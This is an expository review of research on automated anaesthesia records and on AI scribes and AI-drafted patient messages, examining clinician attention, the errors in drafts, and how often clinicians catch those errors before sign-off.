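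### The fear and the reply

In a 1986 letter to the journal *Anesthesiology*, T. A. Noel warned that computerised records might be dangerous. Noel suggested that anaesthetists who no longer had to scan the vital signs and write them down would pay less attention to the patient's state, as Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) recount in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*. On this view, charting by hand helps because clinicians must look at a blood pressure before they can write it down. Some specialists still think so. A 2026 guideline for laboratory animals, *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*, says that charting by hand takes longer but promotes focus on the animal and the monitors.

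Supporters of automated records reply that writing takes the clinician's eyes off the patient. Five months after Noel's letter, the same journal printed one from Sarnat (1986) titled *Do not fear computerized anesthesia records*. Gravenstein (1986) made the case at length in *The automated anesthesia record*. Putting a patient to sleep with ether used to take over 15 minutes, and the anaesthetist could spend almost five of them measuring and charting. With modern drugs, the patient is ready for a breathing tube within about two minutes. The anaesthetist then has to place the tube, check it, tape it down, connect the ventilator and adjust the gases, all while the patient's blood pressure falls and rises again. This leaves no hand free to write, so the anaesthetist fills in the chart later, from memory or by estimate.

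Lerou, Dirksen and colleagues (1988), in *Automated charting of physiological variables in anesthesia*, compared handwritten and automated charts of the same 30 eye operations. The anaesthetists knew that their charts would be checked against the automated ones. The researchers assumed that each handwritten value held until the anaesthetist wrote a new one, which favoured the handwritten charts. Even so, those charts lacked data for 8% to 31% of the time, depending on the variable. The missing share reached 62% in the first 15 minutes and 76% in the last ten.

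This weakens Noel's argument, because charting by hand can only make people look at a reading if they write it down at the time, and in the busiest minutes they mostly didn't. The argument may still hold for the long, quiet middle of an operation, when charting was more regular and boredom is the more likely problem. Lerou and colleagues themselves listed "less awareness of the time course and detail of anesthetic events" among the possible disadvantages of automation.

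### Three experiments in operating theatres

Few hospitals had working systems even by the early 1990s. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Computerizing the Anesthesia Record*, Gardner and Prakash (1994) put record-keeping at 10% to 20% of an anaesthetist's time. They favoured computers but accepted that the opponents might be right, and asked for data.

Allard, Dzwonczyk and colleagues (1995), in *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time*, tested the fear almost exactly as Noel had stated it. They filmed 66 operations, 37 with a handwritten chart and 29 with an automatic one. In 55 of these, a doctor walked in unannounced, had the anaesthetist turn away from the monitors, and asked for the current values of eight readings. The kind of chart made no significant difference to how well anaesthetists remembered the values, although those with a handwritten chart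 should have remembered more if writing a number down helps people remember it. Allard and colleagues called this a test of vigilance, though knowing the current readings is closer to situation awareness.

The automatic system also saved very little time. Charting took 14.1% of the operation by hand and 12.4% with the system. The difference, about two minutes in a two-hour operation, was not statistically significant. The anaesthetists spent less time writing, but they seem to have spent the time they saved struggling with a badly designed interface. So the study mainly compared two kinds of clerical work, rather than clerical work with none.

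An experiment published the same year avoided this problem by giving the chart to a human assistant. Nine trainee anaesthetists kept the record themselves in half of 36 routine operations and left it to the assistant in the other half. From time to time a false abnormal value appeared on the monitor. The trainees noticed it as often and as quickly whether or not they were keeping the chart. In shorter operations they were slower to respond during the middle phase, but only when they were writing. This supports the reply to Noel, though with nine trainees it could easily be chance.

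The third experiment took place in heart surgery, where the anaesthetist has far more to do. In *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography on task distribution* (1997), Weinger, Herndon and Gaba followed senior trainees through 20 coronary bypass operations, randomly assigning each one an electronic or a handwritten record. An observer logged the trainee's activity under 32 categories, from the start of anaesthesia until the heart-lung machine took over. At random moments an alarm light came on, and the researchers timed the trainee's response.

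After the breathing tube was in, trainees with the electronic record spent less time charting and more time looking at the monitors and talking to the supervising doctor. This is the opposite of what Noel feared, although looking at a monitor is not the same as looking at a patient. These trainees responded to the light about as quickly as the others, and their workload was similar.

Other factors affected response time far more. Trainees took 57 seconds to react to the light before intubation and 31 seconds afterwards. They were also slow while using an ultrasound probe to image the heart. Staff charted by hand before intubation in only four of the 20 operations, which agrees with what Gravenstein and Lerou had described ten years earlier.

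An anaesthetist who notices an alarm light might still miss slow blood loss. The light appears suddenly and has only one meaning, whereas slow blood loss shows up as several readings drifting together.

### Twenty anaesthetists in Hong Kong

Tse and colleagues studied the question again about twenty years later, after many hospitals had bought these systems. They recruited 20 anaesthetists at one Hong Kong hospital and randomly assigned ten to use the automated record and ten to use a paper one. Each took over a simulated emergency below-knee amputation from a senior colleague, in a real operating theatre with a mannequin, a surgeon and nurses. The 45-minute case began and ended quietly. In between, the patient reacted to the tourniquet, the team released it, and the patient bled.

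To measure vigilance, the researchers had the scrub nurse make the noise of a suction tube six times during the case and checked whether the anaesthetist noticed. In a real operation, this noise often means that the patient is losing blood. To test situation awareness, an experimenter telephoned and asked nine questions, such as what the patient's normal blood pressure was, what the most likely cause of a drop was, and what would happen if nobody intervened. Participants also rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

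| Measure | Automated record | Paper record |
|---|---|---|
| Suction sounds detected (mean) | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Questions answered correctly (median) | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Workload, 0 to 100 (mean) | 34.2 | 46.7 |
| Share of coded time spent entering data (mean) | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Completeness of the record (median) | 100% | 75% |

Tse and colleagues concluded that the automated record reduces workload and improves the chart "without compromising vigilance". The identical detection rates look like strong support for that, but they are much weaker than they look, because individual anaesthetists varied so widely. The standard deviation was 32.6 points in one group and 31.6 in the other. With ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

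0 ± 2.10 × √(32.6²/10 + 31.6²/10) ≈ 0 ± 30 percentage points,

where 2.10 is the multiplier for samples of this size. Thirty points is nearly two of the six sounds. The result is therefore compatible with an automated record that makes anaesthetists miss almost two more suction sounds out of six, and equally with one that helps them catch almost two more. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference of ten points, the researchers would have needed about 160 anaesthetists in each group.

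They were more cautious about situation awareness, where they called the result inconclusive. They calculated the power of that comparison as 0.13, meaning that if the slight difference they saw was real, a study this size would detect it only 13% of the time, compared with the usual target of 80%. The questions were also rather easy, with a typical score of eight out of nine, which left little room for one group to do better.

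The paper group also had less practice with its method. The hospital's junior anaesthetists learn on the automated system, and the researchers had to retrain the paper group before the simulation. An unfamiliar method is probably harder work, so some of the 12-point gap in workload may reflect lack of practice. Lack of practice may also have distracted the paper group from the suction sounds. If so, anaesthetists who were used to paper would have detected more than 56.7%, and automation does reduce detection even though the two groups tied. Lack of practice is less likely to explain the gaps in the paper charts, since Lerou's anaesthetists wrote by hand every day and also left plenty of gaps.

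The choice of a sound also matters because Noel's fear was about where anaesthetists look, and a person can hear a suction tube while looking at anything. The two experiments of 1995 test this fear more directly, because the trainees had to see a value on the monitor and Allard's anaesthetists had to have looked recently. None of the four comparisons, which used different measures, found a loss of attention. This makes a very large loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Tse and colleagues add that their case included a crisis and that complacency is more likely when nothing happens, as in most operations.

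### Where the freed attention goes

Anaesthesia staff disagree about whether an automated record makes them less attentive to the patient. *Anaesthesia personnels’ perspectives on digital anaesthesia information management systems* (Leonardsen, Bruun and Valeberg, 2022) reports interviews with nine nurse anaesthetists and nine anaesthetists at three Norwegian hospitals that had recently introduced one. Ten of the 18 thought it made them less vigilant. Four said it let them focus more on the patient, and some people argued both ways in the same interview.

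The ten said the system took their attention away because it gave them too much to do, which was not the problem Noel had predicted. It copies the vital signs, but someone must still register the patient, connect the equipment, enter drugs and events, and close the file. Most of that work falls at the start and end of anaesthesia, when the patient most needs watching. One nurse said that in a short operation you barely finish typing before it is time to stop. The same nurse still wrote charts by hand for major trauma cases and found that this could take up almost all of one team member's time. Both complaints are about data entry, so an automated record that needed less of it might satisfy everybody.

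These are opinions, and people are poor judges of what they fail to notice. But the interviews point to an effect that none of the experiments could have detected, which is that remote monitoring spreads a doctor's attention over several patients. One anaesthetist liked being able to follow several operating theatres at once from a distance. In Norway a nurse anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout, so the patient is not alone.

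Clinicians may also turn their freed attention to something other than work, particularly with a computer at hand, and this is not obviously harmful. Slagle, Porterfield and colleagues (2018), who studied activities unrelated to care during anaesthesia, cite laboratory research in which adding a task to a monotonous job reduced boredom, and a driving simulation in which people kept to their lane better while doing a secondary verbal task. In an earlier study, two of the same researchers watched 172 operations and saw the anaesthesia provider reading in 60 of them, for about a quarter of the middle phase on average and never while the patient was losing consciousness or waking up. Providers responded to an alarm light about as fast when they were reading as when they were not. But they had chosen quiet moments to read, so this is better evidence of sensible timing than of reading being harmless.

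Staff can also stop watching the record itself. In one American malpractice claim, an anaesthesiologist had relied on the monitors to follow the patient and did not see that the automated chart had stopped receiving data. A window for entering drugs covered the graph of vital signs. The finished record had a 93-minute gap, which someone charting by hand would have noticed. The claim alleged a failure to monitor the patient, though the anaesthesiologist may well have been watching the patient the whole time.

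### Eyes on the patient in the consulting room

Automatic record-keeping seems more likely to help doctors attend to the patient in a consultation than during anaesthesia. A doctor who types during a consultation looks at a screen instead of the patient, and an ambient scribe removes most of that typing. An anaesthetist who keeps the record by hand is copying numbers from a monitor they ought to be watching anyway.

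Most of the evidence is doctors' reports about themselves. The exception is *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), in which observers in the room timed how long clinicians looked directly at their patients. Nine specialists at Singapore General Hospital each held two clinics within two weeks of each other, one with the hospital's own AI scribe and one without it, for a total of 169 consultations.

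Clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 69.6% without it. The increase was 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.0) after adjusting for differences between clinicians and between new and returning patients. That is just under 50 seconds of an eleven-minute consultation. Eight of the nine clinicians looked at their patients more with the scribe, and the consultations were about as long as before.

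The result is believable, but the design had several weaknesses. The clinicians chose which clinic would have the scribe. They knew somebody was timing their gaze, and the observer knew whether the scribe was on. Each clinician had only one observer, so there was no way to check how well two observers would agree. Tan and colleagues picked nine clinicians for convenience from the 27 who qualified. All nine were experienced users of the tool, with about 21 years in practice on average. The result may not apply to doctors in their first week with a scribe, who might be distracted by worrying about whether it was working.

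Eye contact is also only a rough guide to attention, because people can look without taking in what they see. Tan and colleagues measured where clinicians looked. Nobody has yet used Allard's method, stopping a doctor at the end of a visit and asking what the patient had said, to test whether clinicians noticed more.

Patients do not consistently report that clinicians pay them more attention when using an AI scribe. In Singapore, 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, but they answered straight after the visit, inside the hospital that had built the tool, and may have wanted to be polite. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) compared routine satisfaction scores at an American medical group and found no change. Scores for whether the provider had listened rose among the clinicians who used the scribe most, but not significantly.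 The largest survey, *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (2026), covered 2,202 patients at Stanford, of whom 70.1% found the scribe helpful. Patients could find it helpful for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about attention.

### Listening and remembering

Doctors are more enthusiastic than these measurements suggest. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, write that eye contact and active listening improved immediately in their Amsterdam clinic, though they measured neither. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026), psychiatrists who tried a scribe on simulated patients described giving the patient their undivided attention, and one said they could "forget paper, forget computer, forget everything". Simulated patients have no previous records to look up and no prescriptions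 to order, so the computer is easier to forget with them than in a real clinic.

*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed and least one-sided account. The researchers interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used a scribe, after shadowing five of them at work. Ten of the 17 said they listened more actively. Only two said they picked up more from the patient's face or body, but this kind of noticing matters most for safety. One of the two mentioned seeing, without having to ask, that a patient was breathing fast or guarding a painful spot.

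Some of the freed attention went back to the computer. Doctors told Huang and colleagues that they could now look up old results, place orders and check medicines while the patient was talking. That may be good care, and it spares the patient a silence, but it takes attention away from listening. As in the English pilot, doctors using the scribe also had to put more into words, and they had to ask patients who pointed to a sore place to name it. Those whose scribe showed a live transcript sometimes stopped the conversation to correct it. Others noticed errors that they had to remember to fix after the visit.

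Five of the 17 thought they remembered their patients less well. One used to glance at last month's note and recall the whole visit within 15 seconds, but found that notes written by the scribe did not have this effect. A few of the English clinicians whom Cresswell and colleagues followed likewise found that a generated summary did not help them recall the consultation as their own notes did. These are self-reports from a handful of people, and no published study has tested clinicians' memory of a visit with and without a scribe.

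If the effect is real, it has at least two possible causes, which call for different remedies. The Toronto doctor suspected that writing the note had fixed the visit in memory, in which case a better draft won't help. Alternatively, a scribe's note may be laid out in an unfamiliar way, or include so much that the important point is hard to find. In that case, a template closer to the doctor's own style might be enough. An experimenter could distinguish between these causes by asking doctors what they remember before they see any note.

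The same doctor had lost a reminder to ask routine questions. When typing during a visit with a feverish patient, the doctor could see if the note was too short, which meant that a routine question was still unasked. With the scribe, there was no note to look at until the patient had left. Another doctor in the study found that listening without typing made it easier to keep track of what still needed asking when patients strayed from the subject. A checklist on the screen might restore the first doctor's reminder, but it would also be another thing to look at.

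## Do clinicians catch the errors in notes and messages written by AI?

A doctor who remembers a visit less well is less able to check the note about it. The number of mistakes that get past sign-off depends on how often drafts contain them and how often clinicians notice them.

Researchers have often counted the errors in drafts but have rarely studied whether clinicians catch them. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, concluded that published evidence doesn't show whether clinicians are competent to review AI-generated notes, or even whether they review them. The most direct experiment used drafted replies to patients, and the best error counts before and after review come from dictation, so both apply to AI scribes only by analogy.

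### What goes wrong in a draft

The simplest error is leaving out something from the visit that belongs in the note. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), two of the five scribes tested on simulated visits left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), one draft left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

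Scribes also invent content. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial products, and two recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Staff who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

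Misattribution errors assign real information to the wrong person. One UC Davis draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. One of the notes that Fox and colleagues examined attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother.

Other errors misstate whether something was being considered, had been ordered or was already done. A heart tracing that the clinician still had to arrange appeared as already done, and a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. The only error that Anderson and colleagues rated as potentially fatal was of this kind. The doctor in a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis had ordered immediate admission and a named antibiotic. According to the note, admission was only being considered, and antibiotics would wait until tests confirmed an infection.

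Some mistakes are easy to see, such as when Meijer and de Jong found the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, at the Amsterdam cardiology clinic. A doctor is more likely to miss an error that sounds plausible. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, gave two examples in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. AI scribes can confuse "do" and "don't" because they sound alike, and one note recorded a patient as a vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat for protein.

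An AI scribe can also pass on a mistake that a person made. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Of the two scribes tested, one carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other 12. In one visit, the patient reported poor hearing and ringing in the ear, but the interpreter translated only the ringing. One scribe then added that the patient had "no other hearing problems". A doctor who speaks no Spanish has no way to catch that. But the same scribe sometimes picked up the original Spanish and recorded symptoms that the interpreter had dropped, which an English-speaking doctor writing the note alone would have missed.

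### How often drafts are wrong

The UC Davis pilot is one of the few studies to count errors in notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported that 18% of these were missing content, 11.5% contained invented content, and 9.3% contained real remarks that the software had misattributed or should have left out. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error scored 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes, or an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the plan had never included it. About two thirds of the drafts had no errors of any concern.

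These figures are probably too low, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They rated their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, without a transcript to check against. If the software left out a detail that the physician had also forgotten, the survey counted the draft as complete. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, which suggests they didn't search the drafts line by line. The severity ratings could be too high or too low, because each came from one physician.

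Two simulations found more errors. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts at MedStar Health in Washington. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note. The residents then checked the drafts for errors. They found 127 in 44 drafts, an average of 2.9 each, and 70% of the drafts had at least one. Missing content made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

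Anderson and colleagues listed the key facts from each of 14 simulated visits and checked the AI-written notes against the list. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing or wrong. The rate was 46% for a free scribe and 17% to 23% for the four commercial ones. Two clinicians judged that the commercial products made about two errors per note that could cause moderate or severe harm. At UC Davis, physicians found a potentially serious error in only one note in 19. The products and cases differed, but a gap this large suggests that the reviewers in the two studies were counting different things.

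Fox and colleagues tried to measure how much the method of counting errors matters. Their notes are also the newest; they generated most of them in August 2026. They used 142 consultations, some recorded with actors as patients and some written for the test, to produce 565 notes. A language model searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models then compared each of those with the transcript, under instructions to reject any they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, many of them repeats of the same error, in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

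They then reviewed a fifth of the notes again, changing only the instruction to make it more lenient. The share of proposed errors that the reviewing model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and upheld 32 of 33. The team had also mixed in 13 rejected errors, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine. The strict count may therefore be too low, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a supposed error. Fox works at Composo, which runs automated evaluations of AI output, and so has some interest in the result, but the team released its findings and prompts so that others can rerun the analysis.

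| Study | Drafts | How errors were found | Drafts with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 356 from real visits | Doctors rated their own visits from memory | 32% |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 from scripted visits | Residents who had read the scripts aloud searched the drafts | 70% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 from simulated visits | Researchers used a list of key facts | Not given (26.3% of key facts missing or wrong) |
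| Fox and colleagues | 565 from recorded and scripted visits | Language models used the transcript and a strict standard | 31.3% |

The similar results in the first and last rows are probably a coincidence. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the study's figure falls to 24.8%. We also can't tell from these counts whether scribes have improved since 2024, because no two studies used the same method.

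In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, users of both scribes tested said that clinically significant inaccuracies came up "occasionally". Blease and colleagues surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used a scribe. Of these users, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation, and about half considered the errors minor or insignificant. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history.

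### Compared with what a clinician would write

An error rate for AI scribes means little without one for people, who also forget and misreport things. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the visits. Researchers normally treat these notes as the correct answer, but every one had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was stricter than good practice requires, since a concise note can properly leave things out, but the result shows that a strict enough reviewer will find fault with almost any note. The paper also cites a scribe vendor's comparison, in which raters found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

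In the largest direct comparison, clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was especially large for a patient with acute back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. The recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

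The clinicians in this study wrote their notes from a recording, for research, and probably took more care than a busy doctor would. Scores on the scale also depend partly on the rater's taste. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on a version of the scale barely correlated (r = 0.07). Still, differences in taste are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points.

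A more basic limitation is that the study compared human notes with AI drafts that no clinician had reviewed. In practice, a doctor reads and corrects the draft, and the quality of the final note depends on how well the doctor does that.

### Four planted errors

The MedStar group tested this with messages. PcMED Project, a website that summarises research for clinicians, describes the design in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with an AI-generated reply to each. They could edit a reply before "sending" it. Fourteen of the replies were sound and four contained an error that the researchers wanted them to find. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

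- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the four errors in the AI-drafted replies. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 95% that they were helpful and 75% that they were safe to use.

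The researchers suggested that complacency was one cause, since most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but nobody recorded what the physicians read. A physician who didn't know the current vaccination advice could have read the whole draft and still missed the error. All the participants worked from drafts, so we also can't tell how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing a reply themselves.

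The miss rate is imprecise as well. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, and four errors are a small sample of the possible ones. Physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for the answer, or more careful because they knew that researchers would look at their edits. More than one draft in five contained an error, and if errors are rarer in practice, physicians have less reason to expect them there.

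The physicians had good reason to call the drafts trustworthy, since most of what they read was correct and they learned nothing about their mistakes during the task. But they evidently didn't distinguish the routine replies from the two that concerned an emergency. Lee and See called this kind of distinction resolution.

In real clinics, doctors ignore most drafted replies. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies of these drafts in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*. In three live trials, clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of them. This protects patients from many bad drafts, but doctors presumably keep the ones that look right, where errors are harder to see. In one study in the review, physicians judged that about 7% of the unedited drafts for hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

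Drafts from newer models still leave out the important question. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of messages between patients and doctors, with drafts from several current models. A 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she still felt sick. An AI draft suggested changes to her diet, whereas her doctor had asked whether she might be pregnant.

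### Why editing is a poor measure of checking

Hospitals can't plant errors in everyday work, so some measure how much clinicians edit the AI's drafts. In vendor-supplied data on 960 UC Davis notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and signed 14.9% of the notes without edits. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

Physicians may have checked the 14.9% of notes they left unchanged, since a doctor who reads a correct draft carefully has no reason to edit it. They found nothing wrong with two thirds of the drafts they rated. If they had edited only to correct errors, they would have left far more than 14.9% unchanged, so they evidently edited many drafts for other reasons.

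In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they edited drafts to correct errors and restore lost details, but also to suit the conventions of their specialty and the demands of billing and the law. This may be why ear, nose and throat doctors at UC Davis changed a median of 34% of each note and family doctors 8%. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, eight people classified the changes in notes from 200 visits. Most changes concerned clinical facts, most often orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Clinicians therefore do correct the substance of drafts, but studies of edits cover only the errors that someone found.

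Physicians may also edit a draft without catching its errors. In the message experiment, each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of physicians, while at most 45% sent the reply unchanged. So for each error, at least 20% of physicians edited the draft but left the error in. An edit rate would therefore overstate how many physicians reviewed the draft carefully.

A hospital could still learn something from edit rates by tracking each doctor's rate over time. If a doctor who used to change a tenth of each note now changes almost nothing, either the software has improved or the doctor has stopped reading the notes. To find out which, the hospital would have to compare some signed notes with recordings of the visits.

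### The difficulty of seeing what isn't there

Biro, Handley and colleagues argued that missing content may be the hardest error for a clinician to identify. As with the silent aid in Skitka's experiments, nothing prompts the doctor, who must remember what the patient said. This is harder after seeing several other patients.

Omissions can be harder to notice in a well-organised draft. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested often left out the diagnosis. In one case the clinician had told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included all the resulting advice but never named the illness. A doctor who knows the diagnosis can easily fill it in mentally while reading, without realising that the next reader can't.

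The evidence from messages doesn't support the argument, however. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in the MedStar experiment caught harmful gaps in the replies about as often as they caught factual mistakes, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That may be because they could reread the patient's message on the screen and use their medical knowledge to work out what the reply should contain, whereas a doctor signing a note has only a memory of the conversation. If this explanation is right, doctors should miss more gaps in notes than in messages, and more when they sign notes at the end of the day than straight after the visit, but neither prediction has been properly tested.

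The reported frequency of missing content also depends on the reviewer. It made up about 70% of the errors in the MedStar drafts and 76% in the study by Anderson and colleagues, but only 23% of the findings that remained after the strict review by Fox and colleagues. A reviewer can always argue that a missing detail was not important enough to include. The studies differ less in the share of notes affected. Fox and colleagues found missing content in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis.

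### When checking was somebody's job

Before language models, many hospitals paid professional transcriptionists to correct the text that speech recognition software produced from doctors' dictation, before the doctors reviewed and signed it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes produced this way, dictated by doctors in Massachusetts and Colorado in 2016. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared it with the note at each stage.

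| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the errors that could have affected a patient's care, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. Comparing these rates is unfair to the doctors, because they had only the difficult errors left to find. The doctors also caught some errors that a trained specialist had missed, so a second reader was clearly useful.

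But the study also has evidence that some doctors barely looked at the notes they signed. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks around it for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Doctors could have noticed the marks even if they didn't remember the visit. Half the notes had waited more than 23 hours for a signature, so many doctors were probably clearing a backlog.

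The transcriptionists had several advantages over a doctor reviewing a scribe's draft. Checking was their main task, they had the recording, and the software's errors often made no sense, such as "cereal" for "serial". Language models remove many of these errors. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, only about a fifth of the errors in the scribes' transcripts reached the notes. But the remaining errors appear in fluent sentences, where a transcriptionist would also find them harder to spot.

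Zhou and colleagues warned that errors might increase if hospitals left all the editing to doctors who had no time for it. Hospitals that use AI scribes have mostly done this. The software now does the transcriptionist's work as well as the typing, and the doctor is the only person who reads the draft before it enters the record.

### From the draft to the record

Simple arithmetic connects the two halves of the question:

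errors reaching the record = notes × error rate × miss rate.

At the UC Davis rate of 5.3%, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about one draft a day with a potentially serious error (20 × 0.053 ≈ 1.06). Nobody has measured how often doctors miss such errors in notes, so the following estimates are only illustrative. If doctors missed two thirds of them, as the physicians in the message experiment did, about 0.71 notes a day would enter the record with such an error (1.06 × 0.67), or between three and four in a working week. If they missed half, as doctors did with the errors that transcriptionists had left, the figure would be about 0.53 a day.

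The two inputs don't match perfectly, because the 5.3% counts only errors that doctors noticed when asked to look. The true error rate is therefore probably higher, and the errors they noticed were probably easier to see than most.

The formula is more useful for working out what happens when the software improves. Doctors may check a more reliable tool less, as operators did in the laboratory, and this could cancel the benefit. That happens only if the miss rate rises by at least as large a factor as the error rate falls. The table shows some cases for 20 notes a day.

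| Tool and doctor | Drafts with a serious error | Miss rate | Errors reaching the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tool, borrowed miss rate | 1.06 | 67% | 0.71 |
| Half the errors, same checking | 0.53 | 67% | 0.35 |
| Half the errors, no checking at all | 0.53 | 100% | 0.53 |
| Present tool, careful doctor | 1.06 | 20% | 0.21 |
| Half the errors, careful doctor checks less | 0.53 | 40% | 0.21 |

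Software that makes fewer errors is most likely to backfire among the doctors who check its drafts best, because their miss rate has the most room to rise. If a doctor already misses two thirds of the errors, the miss rate can rise by half at most, to 100%. Any tool that cuts errors by more than a third therefore leaves a better record, even if this doctor stops reading drafts altogether. If a careful doctor's miss rate goes from 20% to 40%, that cancels the benefit of a tool that makes half as many errors. If this doctor stops checking, more than twice as many errors reach the record as before.

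The miss rate could also rise without any change in the doctor's behaviour. Developers will probably fix the glaring errors first, because users complain about them. The remaining errors will be harder to see, so a doctor who reads just as carefully will catch a smaller share. Even so, fewer errors would reach the record, because some of the glaring ones used to slip through. Auditors who measured only the share of errors caught could mistake this for growing carelessness.

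The arithmetic also gives all serious errors equal weight. A tool that makes half as many serious errors but gets drug doses wrong more often could do more harm than the one it replaced.

### What happens to an error after sign-off

Once a doctor has signed a note, its errors look the same as everything else in the record. A colleague who reads that a patient is allergic to aspirin can't tell that the patient's answer was inaudible. Someone who reads about an examination will assume it took place. The doctor was best able to correct these mistakes because later readers, except perhaps the patient, didn't hear the conversation.

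Zhou and colleagues checked the later records of patients whose signed notes still had blanks and found no sign that these omissions had carried over. But other errors could still spread, because clinicians often copy old text into new notes and software now uses the record too. For example, the reply-drafting tool that Zhao and colleagues described receives the patient's last clinic note, so a false statement in that note could affect what the patient is told next.

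*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this kind of spread. The researchers took hospital records from before language models came into use, added AI-generated content, and had language models summarise them. Even additions that seemed harmless changed what the summaries contained. The researchers also inserted tentative diagnoses that the record didn't support. Some of these appeared in the summaries, and the standard measures of summary quality didn't detect them. Because the added content was artificial and the experiment covered only one round of copying, it can't show how quickly errors build up in a working hospital.

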